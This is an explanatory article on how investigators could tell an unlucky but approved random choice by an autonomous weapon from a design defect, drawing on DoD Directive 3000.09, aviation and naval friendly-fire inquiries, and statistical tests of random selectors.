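# Unlucky Random Draw or Design Defect? Investigating Harm Done by Autonomous Weapons

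## What investigators have to tell apart

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the American law and policy site Just Security, treats the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

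Commanders generally want their weapons to be predictable, but the enemy may then be able to predict them too. A designer might therefore let a weapon choose partly at random which path to fly, which of several incoming targets to take first, or when to switch on its radar. If such a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators have to consider that nothing broke, nobody interfered, and the weapon made a choice its owners had accepted in advance. That explanation hardly comes up when a pump fails or a pilot misreads a dial. Investigators also have to be suspicious of it, because people who expect a weapon to behave erratically can easily mistake a real defect for chance.

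### Why a weapon might choose at random

Suppose a defender has one interceptor and two routes to guard, A and B. An attack fails if the interceptor is on the route the attacker picks, and otherwise gets through. If the defender always guards A, or switches routes in a pattern the attacker has worked out, the attacker takes the other route and gets through every time. If the defender instead chooses by tossing a fair coin before each attack, the attacker gets through only half the time, even if the attacker knows the method.

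The coin has to be fair for this to work. If the defender guards A with probability *p*, an attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and an attack on B succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker who has watched long enough to learn *p* will choose the target with the higher chance of success. That chance is lowest, at one half, when *p* is one half.

A fair coin is no longer the best way to choose which route to guard when the routes are worth different amounts. Suppose A leads to a fuel depot worth 3 units to the defender and B to a storehouse worth 1. If the defender flips a fair coin, the attacker goes for the depot and the defender loses 1.5 units on average. The defender does better by guarding A with a probability *p* that makes the expected loss the same on both routes. Setting 3(1 − *p*) equal to *p* gives *p* = 3/4 and an average loss of 0.75 units whichever route the attacker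 takes. The best available plan therefore deliberately leaves the depot unguarded one time in four, so an investigator who finds the depot burnt and the interceptor waiting on the other road has not yet found anything wrong.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a security game. In the usual version, the defender commits to a set of probabilities first, and the attacker observes them and picks the best reply. Security agencies have used the method for years to schedule people rather than weapons. A program called ARMOR has drawn up randomized schedules for vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a related one, IRIS, has helped assign US air marshals to flights. An unlucky draw in either program leaves a gap in coverage rather than causing a weapon to fire. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari and colleagues, 2025) models a city whose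 defending drones must intercept attacking ones, with the defender committing to a randomized sequence of moves. It is a computational study, not a report on a fielded system.

### The approved distribution

The Department of Defense requires enough testing to give confidence that an autonomous weapon will "function as anticipated" against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Randomness helps against such adversaries but makes the weapon's behavior harder to anticipate. No one can anticipate which route the interceptor will take on a given night, but testers and officials can anticipate, and therefore approve, the set of actions it may choose at random and the probability of each. The approved distribution is this set of actions and probabilities, as accepted before fielding. A draw is one random choice from it, and an unlucky draw is a genuine draw from the approved distribution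 that led to harm.

In practice a weapon would probably need many such lists, one for each situation it can recognize. The interceptor might guard the fuel depot three times in four on an ordinary night and every time its sensors report a large raid. To know whether a draw was proper, an investigator has to know how the weapon classified the situation, and that classification may have been wrong.

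It is less clear who would approve the probabilities. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon ordinarily needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Among other things, they must verify that the way it selects and engages targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. This review seems the natural place to examine a list of probabilities, but the Department exempts several classes of weapon from it. One class is operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack by striking equipment rather than people. A randomized base-defence interceptor could well fall into that class, in which case its probabilities would go through the ordinary acquisition process.

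Updates raise a similar problem. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones in a way that takes the weapon outside what the reviewers accepted. The directive has no rule for deciding whether changing a probability from one in two to three in four counts, and an inquiry might first have to work out which version of the list anyone had agreed to.

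### Five explanations for one burnt truck

In an invented case, an armed drone guards a supply base against small attack drones. At each alarm, it flies out and randomly chooses where to meet the intruder, with a 90% chance of choosing the river and a 10% chance of choosing the road. The designers included the road so that the enemy could not plan around the river. One night the drone fires over the road, and the falling debris kills two allied soldiers in a truck. The investigators have the truck, some fragments of the interceptor and the intruder, and a sentry's report of a flash.

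The incident may have been an unlucky draw, a rare case that the officials who approved the weapon expected to happen occasionally. They knew that an allied truck would be on that stretch of road during about one alarm in fifty. Over 500 alarms, they would have expected fifty interceptions above the road, one of them with a truck underneath.

The weapon may also have malfunctioned, meaning it departed from its specification. A failed memory chip could have left this drone's selector stuck on "road". A coding error could have affected every drone of the type, for instance by making the selector return "road" whenever two alarms arrived within a second of each other.

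A third possibility is interference, in which an enemy feeds the weapon false inputs or alters its software or data. An enemy transmitter imitating satellite navigation signals (spoofing) could have shifted the drone's estimate of its position, so that it selected the river, calculated that it was over the river, and fired over the road. Senator Gallego (2026), in a letter about the Pentagon's autonomy policy, pointed out that a friendly-fire incident could lead the United States to lose access to bases or airspace, which makes adversaries more likely to manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause one.

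The harm may also come from a specification flaw, where the weapon worked as specified but the specification was wrong. Perhaps nobody who wrote the specification thought of night convoys, so it treats the road as empty after curfew and the drone never checks for vehicles at night. Another possible cause is human error in use. The system lets the duty officer block fire on the road while a convoy passes, but the officer may have forgotten to do so or loaded yesterday's map.

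All five stories end with the same truck and the same fragments. They differ in whether the weapon met its specification and in what they imply for the other drones still flying.

| Explanation | Did the weapon follow its specification? | Are other units of the same version at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Yes | Yes, at the rate officials accepted |
| Malfunction, failed part | No | Only if the same part fails in them |
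| Malfunction, coding error | No | Yes |
| Interference | Often yes, but on false inputs; no if the enemy altered the software | Yes, wherever the enemy can repeat the trick |
| Specification flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Human error in use | Usually yes | Only if crews repeat the mistake |

A coding error and a specification flaw are design defects, since every unit of the same version carries them, but the failed chip is not. In an emergency, this distinction matters more than any other, because a design defect is a reason to ground the whole fleet and a single failed chip usually isn't.

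The unlucky draw and the specification flaw are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because a drone can draw fairly from a bad distribution. If one in ten was a reckless figure for a road that allied trucks use, the specification was at fault even though the drone drew fairly.

More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. If the enemy's transmitter prevented the drone from determining its position, the specification required it to continue anyway, and the random draw then happened to select the road, the event may have no single cause.

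It can be hard to tell even a flawed specification from a user's mistake. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If it does, and hits something it shouldn't, one investigator could blame the permissive targeting rule and another could blame the commander for approving the mission based on a twenty-minute-old sighting.

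Outsiders have disagreed about whether a real weapon, the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, acted autonomously in Libya's civil war. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons there, including the Kargu-2. Some analysts concluded from the account that the drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes. Although this dispute is not about randomness, investigators of a randomized weapon would have to settle whether it acted autonomously before they could examine the random draw.

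Investigators also can't assume that the random choice happened inside the drone that crashed. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes software that coordinates multiple drones by combining their sensor feeds and assigning them tasks. It predicts that such software will eventually make decisions across the whole sequence from detection to strike. If a server at headquarters made the choice between river and road, investigators could recover every fragment of the drone and still find no trace of the random draw.

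### What the Pentagon counts as a failure

The glossary of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines two relevant terms. A "failure" is an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to "perform as intended or designed". An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

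The entry on failure lists possible causes that cover most of the explanations for the burnt truck. The list includes malfunctions, software coding errors, human error, and faulty interaction between people and machines. Enemy action takes up the most space, including jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks, and infiltration of the supply chain. Specification flaws are not listed separately, although "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" comes close to describing the forgotten night convoys.

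A sanctioned random choice is not on the Department's list, but the list begins "including, but not limited to", so the omission alone doesn't rule it out. The main definition is harder to meet. A drone that draws "road" from a distribution containing "road" has performed as designed, and it is difficult to say what functionality it lost. The word "perceived" might still make this a failure, since a commander who watches the drone turn away from the river may well think it has gone wrong. But a definition that counted a sound weapon as failed because it surprised an onlooker would be of little use to an inquiry.

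"Unintended engagement" fits better, because it depends on who or what the force struck and not on why. The truck is still hard to classify. The drone was firing at the intruder and the soldiers died underneath, so their deaths fall under the part about collateral damage, but it's unclear whether they were beyond the commander's intent. Someone defending the weapon could argue that they weren't, because officials had accepted about one such truck in 500 alarms. A critic could reply that accepting a general risk to one's own side doesn't mean accepting these deaths, and the definition doesn't settle which reading is correct. The Department says that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not never engaging targets. This leaves room for an approved distribution that includes some harm, but it doesn't tell an investigator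 how to classify that harm when it occurs. The classification has legal consequences for everyone from the designer to the commander.

These definitions may have changed in 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's article came out. As of early December there is no readily found public report that the Pentagon has issued it, so the wording on failure may or may not still be in force.

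The public argument over the update has mostly been about other parts of the text. A writer in Just Security wants a clearer definition of "specific target group" and of where newer AI planning tools belong. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves, so that the policy would at least cover a random choice made at headquarters. Gallego came closest to the problem of the truck by asking how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US service members. The memorandum's own definitions don't help much. The White House defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, "including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". An unlucky draw is neither a malfunction nor an attack, and it need not involve any loss of performance.

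There is no well-known inquiry into a deliberately randomized weapon, and neither Just Security nor CSIS mentions such a weapon among the systems they discuss. That is weak evidence that no inquiry has ruled on one, since a military could keep the weapon and the finding secret. Still, investigators have no established precedent for the burnt truck. The nearest guidance comes from inquiries into crewed aircraft, air-defence systems and civilian machines.

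## How aviation and military inquiries establish a cause

Most of the methods investigators use after an air crash or a friendly-fire incident would also work for investigating the burnt truck, but some of their habits would mislead them.

### From wreckage to a stated cause

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound from New York to Paris, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many witnesses reported a streak of light, and some people suspected a missile. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil transport accidents in the United States, spent four years on the case.

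Investigators first secured the evidence. Divers and trawlers recovered both flight recorders and more than 95% of the aircraft, and investigators rebuilt much of the fuselage in a hangar. Digital evidence can be easier to lose than wreckage. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, nobody cut power to the cockpit voice recorder after landing, and it recorded over the two hours of audio that investigators wanted. In the case of the burnt truck, someone would have to copy the memory of the base's server and of the other drones before the next alarm overwrote it.

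Investigators next build a timeline. Both of the 747's recorders had stopped at the same instant. The wreckage closest to New York came from around the front of the center fuel tank, so that part of the aircraft had broken away first. With electronic records, much of the work is aligning clocks that are out of sync, usually by finding one event that appears in two logs.

Investigators then list the possible explanations and ask what evidence each would have left. For Flight 800, the list included a bomb, a missile, a structural failure and an explosion of fuel vapor. Laboratories found traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage, which supported a bomb or missile. But no piece had the pitting and tearing that a nearby detonation leaves in metal, and the NTSB rejected both. It concluded that vapor in the center tank had exploded. The NTSB couldn't be certain what ignited the vapor, but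 it considered the most likely source to be a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage in through the fuel-gauge wiring. A good finding often gives different levels of confidence for different steps in the causal chain.

Elimination can lead investigators to name a cause without positive evidence for it, which is a serious problem when the weapon is randomized. Some fire investigators used to rule out every accidental cause they could think of and then call the fire arson, with no positive evidence that someone had set it. NFPA 921, the standard American guide to fire investigation, has rejected this reasoning since its 2011 edition. Engineers investigating a weapon could easily make the same mistake by blaming an unlucky draw when they have found nothing broken. An inquiry would need positive evidence that the draw took place before reaching that conclusion.

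### Keeping safety apart from blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for civil inquiries in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the annex, the only objective of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. Naming a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault.

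A mechanic who fitted the wrong bolt is more likely to admit it if he can't be fired or jailed for the admission, and the airline can then check its other aircraft for the same bolt. The annex therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the inquiry. A national authority can still release the material if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations.

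Annex 13 also sets out who takes part in an investigation. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer. This gives investigators a formal way to consult the people who wrote the software without putting them in charge. These rules don't bind military inquiries, because the convention doesn't apply to military aircraft.

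The US Air Force gets some of the same benefit by holding two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board goes first and can promise witnesses confidentiality, in which case the Air Force may not use those statements to discipline them. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold such statements from a company that a pilot was suing over an ejection injury. An accident board then receives the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records, but not the confidential testimony. It interviews witnesses again without promising confidentiality and writes a public report.

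This arrangement probably makes pilots and mechanics more candid, but outsiders read the less candid account. With a randomized weapon, the most useful witness might be a programmer who had doubts about the selector before the weapon entered service. If she told only the safety board, the Air Force could fix the fault while the public report still attributed the deaths to chance.

### How sure investigators have to be

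Annex 13 sets no numerical standard of proof. The NTSB names a "probable cause". The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is unusual in defining "likely" numerically, as a probability above 66%. An Air Force safety board weighs the evidence using professional judgment and can offer the explanation it finds most likely, because its job is to prevent future crashes and even an unproven explanation may help it do that.

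Until the mid-2010s, the officer in charge of the public accident board needed "clear and convincing" evidence to name a cause. The officer now needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the cause is more likely than not. The old standard could be hard to meet. Captain Jeffrey Haney died in Alaska in November 2010 after a malfunction cut off the oxygen supply in his F-22, and the accident board blamed him for failing to pull out of a dive in time. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the facts in the board's report were not clear and convincing evidence for that opinion.

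Navy command investigations, the type that examined the Gettysburg shootdown, also make findings of fact on a preponderance of the evidence.

All these bodies can conclude that the cause is unknown. Malaysia's 2018 report on Flight MH370, which vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board, stated that the investigators could not determine why it disappeared. An Air Force accident board that can't establish a cause may still list factors that substantially contributed to the accident.

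"Undetermined" would often be the right finding for a randomized weapon, because several explanations compete. If investigators of the burnt truck put the chance of an unlucky draw at 40%, a coding error at 35% and enemy interference at 25%, no explanation would meet the standard of being more likely than not. But a 35% chance that every drone of the type carries a lethal coding error is a strong reason to ground them. A commander who waits for the inquiry to name a cause before grounding them is applying the standard for establishing a cause to a decision about preventing further harm.

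### The Vincennes tapes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry.

Crew members said the aircraft was descending and picking up speed as it approached. Some had also linked it to an identification code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team compared these accounts with data tapes from Aegis, the system that connects the ship's radars, computers and missiles. According to the tapes, the aircraft had climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it. It was at roughly 12,000 feet, inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, when the ship fired.

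The investigators thought the military code had probably appeared because an operator left the ship's identification equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft while the airliner flew on. They found no technical explanation for the reported descent. They thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led operators to distort what they read without realizing it.

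The inquiry correctly found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design left altitude off the large displays in front of the captain. An operator had to read the figures from a smaller screen and work out whether they were rising or falling. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and called for a better way to display altitude, which suggests that the design played some part in what happened.

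Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had to rely on several apparently sincere witnesses who reported a descent that never happened. Witnesses to a randomized weapon's behavior could be wrong in a similar way. Operators who have heard that a drone is erratic may remember an ordinary turn as a wild one, or dismiss a real malfunction as normal for that drone. An inquiry has to get the weapon's own record of what it did, preferably before interviewing witnesses.

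### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, on the night of 21–22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Gettysburg was in the Red Sea protecting the carrier from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The first missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and a helicopter crew picked them up. The second missile missed.

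The investigators had no wreckage from the F/A-18 that the Navy cruiser shot down. A US official said it was probably at the bottom of the sea, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. But the investigators had access to the aircrews and the ship's watch team, and they had nearly a year before the Navy published their 152-page report, partly redacted, in December 2025.

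The trouble began well before that night. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). One strike group official told investigators that the crews moved from each exercise to the next without ever having time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

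The equipment was also failing. In the preceding days, the Gettysburg had repeatedly lost Link 16, the datalink that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, had several intermittent faults. According to the investigators' findings in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed outdated information or failed to display encrypted replies. Nobody had properly reported these problems up the chain of command.

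Air Force Times gives the most detailed timeline, in UTC. The carrier launched its planned strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. His ship had not helped plan the strikes, and members of his watch team did not understand when the aircraft were due to leave or return.

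As the last jets flew back, the watch in the cruiser's combat information center was changing. The incoming watch didn't know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning. Observers on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Super Hornets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

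The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first crew watched one missile climb, turn and come toward their jet. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the system had been showing an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The second crew saw the first jet explode and lit their afterburners. The motor of the missile fired at them burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

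TWZ puts the attack shortly before 2 a.m. local time, but 11:25 p.m. Zulu is 2:25 a.m. in Yemen. An inquiry would have to resolve this discrepancy of roughly half an hour to determine whether a warning came before or after a launch.

The investigators called the incident preventable. They judged that people across the strike group had enough information and time to stop it but did not challenge what they were hearing firmly enough. They also thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports. That was a lot to expect, since the two launches came about a minute apart. They were harshest about the captain's decision to fire, which they called neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training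 for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, approved the report and wrote that he too had failed, by not adding up the risks that had accumulated in the group.

The role of the faulty equipment is unclear. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, cites a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the IFF system. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. The full report offers a way to reconcile these accounts, since the investigators thought the captain could have understood the faults and worked around them, and so treated the broken equipment as a condition he should have managed.

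That may be fair to the captain, but it is a poor guide for the rest of the fleet. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The IFF problem was therefore a design defect. Someone who read only the official summary would think the Gettysburg's crew was badly prepared and wouldn't know that other ships had the same flaw. An inquiry into a randomized weapon could make the same mistake if it attributed the harm to an unlucky draw or the duty officer's error and mentioned a shared coding error only in the annexes.

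The public also can't tell exactly what consequences the people involved faced, because the Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes him as leaving after a standard two-year tour. Both may be accurate, because the Navy uses "relieved" for both routine handovers and dismissals. Some of the aircrew had already circulated their own accounts, which ended up on social media. They told investigators they were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

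### What a first statement settles

Inquiries take months, but commanders have to say something within days. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

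The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes surface-to-air systems as the first suspects in the loss of three F-15Es. Within days, The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. TWZ could not confirm this independently but thought that the physical evidence fitted. One F-15E had spun down with its tail fins gone and its engines on fire, and everyone aboard the three jets had got out alive. Both facts suggested small warheads striking from behind rather than heavier missiles from the ground, though TWZ did not rule out the latter.

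CENTCOM's original wording could cover a fighter on an air-defence patrol, so the new account doesn't strictly contradict it, but it does change what investigators would examine. If a ground battery had fired, they would look at its crew, its radar and perhaps an automated engagement mode, such as the one that came under suspicion when American Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003. For an F/A-18, they would start with one pilot and what he could see. As far as the public record shows, the matter is still officially open. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets only as lost to friendly fire, and no report of a completed inquiry could readily be found by early December.

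Even less is known about the US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, CENTCOM preliminarily assessed that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" and said that a full investigation was under way. The pilot was in good condition. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Iran's armed forces had said the day before that another American F-16 fired by mistake, while an Iranian news agency gave a different account. CENTCOM did not identify the weapon or the type of the other aircraft, or say why the crew had chosen the wrong target, if a crew chose it. According to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), it wasn't clear whether anything had hit the F-16. The headline of CBS News' *Downing of U.S.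 F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) nevertheless included the word "confirmed".

CENTCOM's phrase is new. On the day of the statement, a Pentagon spokesman objected to the word "friendly" and announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in its official terminology, according to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency. "Friendly fire" describes who hit whom and leaves the reason open, while the new term, probably unintentionally, implies that someone or something targeted incorrectly. That fits a cruiser firing on a fighter mistaken for a missile, but not the burnt truck, where the drone correctly targeted an intruder and the debris fell on allied soldiers. If investigators have to file such a case under "incorrect targeting", they will record an error before establishing that there was one.

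### Where a randomized weapon would defeat them

Investigators tend to answer the questions on their form. The standard outline for an Annex 13 final report has headings for the crew, the weather, the recorders and the wreckage, among others, but none for whether a machine made a random choice and whether anyone had approved it. The Gettysburg investigators could judge the captain's decision against procedures and the information available to him. To do the same for the burnt truck, they would need the approved distribution in force that night and a record of how the drone had classified the situation. Somebody has to think to ask for both early, because a later software update might replace them.

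They would also need to examine the software without relying on its maker's account of it. Otherwise, known faults could go undisclosed. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay published before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, alleged that the Gettysburg's software arrived with known faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship. He also alleged that it sometimes delayed three kinds of message that could have identified the jet, including the encrypted IFF reply. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his claim of concealment should be treated with caution. He was at least partly right about the technical faults, because the Navy later acknowledged the fleet-wide IFF problem.

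Investigators from outside the country that built an aircraft often lead the civil inquiry, and they can call on the manufacturer's engineers through that country. In a military inquiry, the service that bought the weapon investigates it by default, with help from the company that sold it, and both would rather blame an unlucky draw than a coding error. An independent team would have to be able to run the weapon's software itself, on inputs it chooses.

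Publication is the hardest problem. The Navy withheld many of the Gettysburg conclusions, and the Naval Safety Command's public reading room lists "None" under redacted safety investigation reports. A military would have stronger reasons to hide a weapon's probabilities. A list of which situations trigger which probabilities would reveal to an enemy what the weapon's sensors can recognize. The probabilities themselves could also help an enemy, because a real weapon's distribution may be less carefully balanced than that of the defender who guards the fuel depot three times in four. In theory, that defender loses nothing by announcing the figure, having already assumed that the attacker knows it. Censors would therefore probably black out the number a reader needs to judge whether an unlucky draw is believable. A panel of outsiders with security clearances could check the number and publish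 only its verdict, though the soldiers' families would then have to trust it.

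## Checking that the random choice was a genuine one

Before calling the burnt truck an unlucky draw, investigators need four records from the moment of the alarm: the approved distribution in force, the inputs the drone was using, the random number it used, and the action it selected. Without the random number, investigators can't distinguish a drone whose selector has jammed on "road" from one that drew "road" fairly.

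### From a seed to a road

Computers usually get their random-looking numbers from a formula. A toy version takes the last number, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. The starting number is called the seed, and anyone who has the seed and the formula can reproduce the sequence.

To turn these numbers into choices, the drone could divide each one by 16, then fly to the river if the result is below 0.9 and to the road otherwise. The first seven alarms would send it to the river, and the eighth, which gives 15/16, or about 0.94, would send it to the road. To rerun the eighth choice, investigators need to know the seed and that seven choices came before it.

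The toy formula sends the drone to the road one time in sixteen instead of one in ten, because it cycles through the sixteen numbers from 0 to 15 and only 15 leads to the road. An enemy could also predict its choices by trying all sixteen seeds by hand. A real weapon would need a formula whose output is hard to predict and a seed that nobody could guess, perhaps taken from electrical noise in a circuit. Some devices take every number directly from such noise, with no formula or seed, so investigators can rerun a choice only if the device saved the number.

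### Checking one choice

Investigators first have to establish that they are testing the software that was on the drone that night. They usually compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. A mismatch could mean that someone installed an update without approval or that an enemy changed the code. Test results from earlier versions may not apply to the version on the drone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists frequent configuration changes among the reasons testers find it hard to generalize from particular tests.

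Investigators next rerun the recorded decision with the same software, inputs and seed. If the drone's log shows "road" but the replay gives "river", a memory chip may have failed on the night, the log may be incomplete, or the software's arithmetic may not be exactly repeatable, which is a common problem with AI models.

If the replay also gives "road", that is weaker evidence that the selector worked correctly than it may seem, because a coding error would be repeated in the replay. Suppose an error makes the selector return "road" whenever two alarms arrive within a second of each other, as they did that night, and the random number was 0.41. Every replay will give "road", even though 0.41 corresponds to "river" in the approved distribution. To catch the error, someone has to look up 0.41 in that distribution and compare the results. This is best done with a second program, written from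 the approved distribution by people who have never seen the first program.

The selected action also has to match what the drone did. If the selector properly chose the river but radar shows the drone over the road, the random choice was fine and investigators should look at the navigation.

A choice can pass all these checks and still not be genuinely random if the seed was not random. If the toy drone restarts with seed 7 every evening, it will go to the road at the eighth alarm of every night. An enemy who counted the alarms could be waiting there. To find this fault, investigators have to look at how the software gets its seeds and at earlier draws from the same generator.

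The investigators can also rerun the recorded alarm with 10,000 fresh seeds. The drone should choose the road about 1,000 times, and a count outside 940 to 1,060 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The test uses that night's inputs, so the two-alarm error would show up as the drone choosing the road all 10,000 times. The test would not detect a bad source of seeds, because the investigators supply their own.

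### How many draws it takes to notice a bias

Suppose the logs hold 500 earlier choices that drones of this type made under the same approved distribution. Investigators would expect about 450 trips to the river and 50 to the road. They find 430 and 70. The chi-square test measures how surprising that is. For each action, they take the difference between the observed and expected counts, square it, and divide by the expected count. Then they add the results:

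20²/450 + 20²/50 = 0.89 + 8.00 = 8.89

With two possible actions, a fair generator gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and above 8.89 about three times in a thousand. Seventy trips to the road are therefore hard to attribute to chance. Sixty trips would have given a value of 2.22, which a fair generator exceeds about 14% of the time, so investigators could have concluded very little from that result.

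Small biases take a lot of draws to notice. If investigators treat any value above 3.84 as a warning, this is how many recorded choices they need for an 80% chance of catching a generator that has drifted from the approved 10%:

| Actual chance of choosing the road | Recorded choices needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 85 |
| 15% | about 320 |
| 12% | about 1,850 |
| 11% | about 7,200 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. A base with two alarms a week would need almost eighteen years to collect 1,850 choices. To detect a modest bias, investigators will therefore have to pool the logs of many bases or rely on new draws in a laboratory. In either case they should leave out the fatal choice, because they would not be investigating if the drone had gone to the river.

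Investigators should also check the order of the choices, because a faulty generator can still produce a good count. A selector that chose the road at exactly every tenth alarm would score a perfect zero on this test, but an enemy could predict every choice. Investigators could, for example, count how often one trip to the road directly follows another. With a fair generator, about one in ten trips to the road should be followed directly by another.

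### Three lotteries that went wrong

The best-documented failures of random selection come from public lotteries rather than weapons. On 1 December 1969, US officials drew birthdays from a bowl to decide the order in which young men would be liable for the draft during the Vietnam War. They had put each date in a capsule and loaded a box one month at a time, pushing each new month's capsules in with the earlier ones. According to a newspaper account quoted in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971), this mixed January's capsules with the others eleven times and December's only once. A colonel shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Officials then poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them, and the people drawing mostly picked from the top.

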